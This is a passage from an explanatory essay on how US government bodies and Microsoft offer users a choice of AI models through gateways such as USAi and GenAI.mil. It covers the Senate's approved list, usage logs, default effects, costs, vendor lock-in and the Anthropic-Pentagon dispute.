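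On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

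The dispute shows fairly clearly that a large buyer can't always make a vendor accept a term. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's term although it was almost certain to lose the contract. Money can persuade a vendor to pay for a repair, but a vendor may give up a large contract if it objects to a use on principle or fears for its reputation with other customers. The Pentagon could also make a threat that no university or city council can, and even that didn't make Amodei accept the term by the deadline.

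Hegseth and Amodei were arguing over two uses of Claude, not the quality of its answers. An employee drafting a maintenance report had presumably never attempted either use, and neither man needed that employee's agreement. By September, many civilian staff elsewhere in government had regained access to Claude, which Anthropic was still offering to their agencies for $1, as Will reported, while the Pentagon continued to exclude it. A federal employee's access therefore depended on which department they worked for and which legal power it had used.

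The effects may spread to people who do little military work. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with both military and civilian customers might find a complete ban easier to enforce than a rule for each project. Its engineers on civilian projects would then lose Claude because of the company's military contracts.

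## Offering several models inside one approved system

An institution can keep its data under contract and still let people choose among assistants. It can approve a list of products, each with its own contract, sign-in and licence, or it can run a gateway, its own system through which users reach models from several developers. Sweden's Intric appears to be a gateway, and Amazon did something similar when it let engineers run Claude Code and Codex on its cloud. Both methods restore some of the exit that a single-assistant mandate removes, because someone who dislikes an answer can ask another model without breaking a rule.

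### From sign-in to bill

GSA opened USAi, a gateway for US federal agencies, in August 2025, and has published much of its documentation. When an employee signs in, USAi stores their name, e-mail address and organisation. The employee chooses a model and types a question. USAi adds GSA's standing instructions, sends everything to the cloud service that runs the model, and returns the answer. According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, it logs the question, the answer, any uploaded document, any rating or comment, and the model requested. USAi was free at first, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage charges, as FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reported.

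In late November 2026, GSA's *API Documentation* listed 27 chat models from five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had ten each, Google and xAI three each, and Meta one. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, wasn't among them. GSA decides which models to list, each agency decides which of those its staff may use, and employees choose from the models their agency allows. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk.

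Changing models doesn't get around the standing instructions. Under one that GSA has published, the model must "redirect users' requests around potentially controversial or polarizing topics quickly". An official who works on immigration may therefore find that every model on the menu tries to change the subject. But that pattern would give her a good clue that the gateway is responsible, so she could complain to the right people.

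Other obstacles affect only some of the models. Agencies can also connect their own programs to USAi without GSA's standing instructions. For these connections, GSA applies a Microsoft filter for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm to the OpenAI and xAI models, but adds no filter of its own to the rest. A program that summarises violent case files might therefore fail with GPT and work with Claude.

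### What a switch records

Suppose the 10,000-user institution from the earlier example ran a gateway and paid $20 a month for each person's use of the most popular model. If an update makes that model worse at long documents, the 400 dissatisfied users can switch to a rival the same day. The developer immediately starts losing up to $8,000 a month, whereas under the fixed licence it lost nothing until renewal.

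When a user switches models within the approved system, the institution learns more than it would from a cancellation. An administrator could see in the log that someone uploaded a 90-page report, gave the first model's summary a low rating, and sent the same report to a second model two minutes later. That user has both left the first model and complained about it without writing to anyone.

Totals from such a log can mislead, because people often save a second model for difficult work. Suppose the default model handles 900 easy requests and 100 hard ones, and satisfies users on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. A rival handles 100 easy requests and 400 hard ones, and satisfies users on 97% and 70% of them, respectively. The rival is better at both kinds of work, yet its overall satisfaction rate is 75.4%, compared with 91.5% for the default. An institution needs to compare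 the models on similar or identical requests. USAi's chat page lets users send the same prompt to several models, according to GSA.

### Most people keep the default

GSA's *Rules of behavior* tell USAi users to explore several models to find the best fit. Few people did this in an earlier tool, GSA chat, which the agency built for its own staff. About 35% of the workforce, or 3,959 employees, used it in the five weeks after its launch in March 2025. A GSA evaluation found that 82% of them used only the default model and 16% gave feedback on an answer.

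If the 400 dissatisfied users behaved like GSA's staff, only 72 would try another model. The developer would lose at most $1,440 of its $200,000 a month, a drop it could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The estimate of 72 is probably too low, because half of GSA's users had sent six prompts or fewer and had hardly begun to form a preference, while people whose daily work has just become harder have a good reason to try another model.

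Still, whoever sets the default effectively chooses the model for most users. An institution could use this by randomly assigning new users different defaults. The groups would then have similar work on average, so the institution could learn something about the models by comparing the groups' ratings, even if hardly anyone switched.

### Who sees the record

Under the USAi privacy policy, each agency's administrators can see its logs for a limited time before the system deletes them. The companies that supply the models have no access to prompts, answers or uploaded documents. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said GSA itself works with data on which agencies use the tools, how many people use them, for what purposes and to what effect.

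A developer can presumably tell when payments for its model fall, but it can't read the conversations that would explain the fall. It may learn less than under a direct licence with ratings switched on, because USAi stores a thumbs-down with the agency's data. As with an ordinary institutional licence, the developer receives the useful part of the record only if somebody removes the personal details and sends it on.

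GSA is well placed to do this because it deals with many agencies and all five developers. In February 2026 Whitman said that GSA was documenting agencies' feedback, forming a board of agency representatives and planning a public report on the programme's first six months. A report that gave each model's share of use by type of task, and illustrated common failures with a few invented examples, would help developers without exposing anyone's conversations.

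The log may also discourage some users. An employee who knows that an administrator can read her questions may not want to ask the assistant to explain something she is already supposed to know.

### Three assistants for the Pentagon

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, began in December 2025 with one assistant, Google's Gemini. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff he expected every member of the department to log in and use it immediately. For more than eight months, people who followed that instruction had no other assistant on the platform.

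OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that staff could use it from 31 August, after months of security testing. xAI's Grok arrived the same day, but Claude did not, because of the dispute over permitted uses.

The platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million when the two assistants arrived, according to Fortune (2026). By late September, more than 2 million people had used it in a single week, Graham (2026) reported. The wider choice may have attracted some of them, but Hegseth's instruction would also explain high use, and the totals don't show which assistant people preferred.

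Lopez described the new arrangement as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". That should work well for a single question, but switching assistants permanently is harder. ChatGPT has its own projects and custom versions, and Grok has its own workspaces and reusable "playbooks", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A logistics planner with six months of files in one assistant would have to move or rebuild them to switch.

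### The Senate's approved list

The US Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT in March 2026. Copilot comes with the Senate's Microsoft software, and each employee can also have one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to a notice obtained by FedScoop. The Senate can count how many people choose each licence, but these counts show only their initial choice. To learn whether employees remain satisfied, it would have to let them switch licences and record when they did.

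All three products on the list are chatbots. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate staff may not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI regulation. Chen (2026) reported in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* that the rules bar tools that can independently reach internal drives, e-mail or Teams chats, which excludes Claude Code. There are sound security reasons for this, but a staff member who wants an agent gains nothing from a second chatbot, so the number of products on a list is a poor guide to how much choice it offers. Chen noted that the House of Representatives also allows Claude Pro.

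### Two developers inside Copilot

Microsoft has added Anthropic's models to Copilot, which previously relied on OpenAI's. In March 2026 the company announced two features for Researcher, Copilot's research agent, according to Allwork.Space's *Microsoft’s Latest Copilot Upgrade Lets AI Systems Work Together Like Colleagues* (2026). In Critique, GPT writes a response and Claude reviews it before the user sees it. In Council, the user compares different models' responses side by side.

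Critique takes users less effort than Council, but it will miss some mistakes because models from different developers still share many errors. Users of Critique may also never find out that GPT's first draft was wrong, whereas Council shows them where the models disagree.

The four arrangements give users quite different kinds of choice.

| System | Developers or products offered | Who sets the menu | What the user chooses |
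|---|---|---|---|
| USAi | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta | GSA, then each agency | A model for each question |
| GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | The Pentagon | An assistant for each task |
| US Senate | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT | The Sergeant at Arms, who runs its administration | Gemini or ChatGPT, alongside Copilot |
| Copilot's Researcher | OpenAI and Anthropic | Microsoft | Which answer to use, in Council |

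### What the extra models cost

In April 2026 the Senate's cybersecurity team was assessing about 40 AI tools, and the Sergeant at Arms had requested $2.8 million for staff licences in the next financial year, according to Roll Call (2026).

A shared gateway reduces duplicate vetting. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said that agencies had been solving the same problems "over and over and over again in different ways", and that USAi could spare them months of security authorisation. He was promoting a service that had just started charging, but his argument is sound, because if 25 agencies want models from the same five developers, one organisation can do most of the testing once.

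However, the way an institution pays for models can limit users' choice in practice. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) quotes Whitman on the "crossover point" at which unlimited use at a fixed price per seat becomes cheaper than paying by the token. Suppose a seat costs $20 a month and a million tokens cost $4, so the crossover is at five million tokens. Someone who uses eight million would cost the agency $32 by the token, so it saves $12 by buying a seat. But if that person moves two million tokens of work to a rival, the agency pays an extra $8 and saves nothing on the seat, which gives its finance office a reason to discourage switching.

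Agencies can use USAi's data to decide which licence to buy, so a period of free choice may well end with a single assistant. That decision would still be better than one made without evidence from users, but the agency would then stop collecting such evidence unless it kept the gateway open for some of its staff.

### When the gateway is the thing nobody can leave

Users who can choose among models may still be unable to leave the system that offers them. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps had adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred AI platform by February 2026, according to an article carried by JTNC, a military networking centre. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Adding two developers makes the department less dependent on Google, but it doesn't help a sergeant who finds the platform itself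 slow or awkward.

Depending on a government gateway is probably less risky than depending on a vendor's. GSA modelled USAi's API on OpenAI's, so an agency that leaves could probably reuse much of its code with another service that uses the same format. Whitman has said that agencies shouldn't be "beholden" to what they choose, and that GSA would be content if a better service came along.

Office software is harder to leave. In GSA's survey of its own staff, the most common drawback of GSA chat, chosen by 52%, was that it didn't fit into their existing work. Copilot avoids this problem because it is part of the office suite. When a Copilot user prefers Claude's answer to GPT's, Microsoft can move business from OpenAI to Anthropic, but the institution still pays Microsoft. Adding models gives Microsoft more bargaining power over the developers and the institution one less reason to leave.

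The owner of a gateway can also remove a model for everyone at once. On 27 February 2026, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi on President Trump's orders. GSA says it reversed the removal after the court injunction of 26 March. Users could do nothing about either decision, although those whose agencies offered other developers' models could keep working.

A technical failure of the gateway would have cut off every model. Suppose two models are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, independently. Both are then down only 0.0025% of the time. But if users reach them through a gateway that is also down 0.5% of the time, they have no assistant slightly more than 0.5% of the time, about the same as with a single assistant and no gateway.

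Users still have to rely on complaints when the fault is in the gateway itself, but such faults should be easier to fix than faults in a model. If enough officials report that USAi avoids questions about immigration, GSA can rewrite one sentence of its instructions and test the result the same day, without asking any developer to retrain a model.
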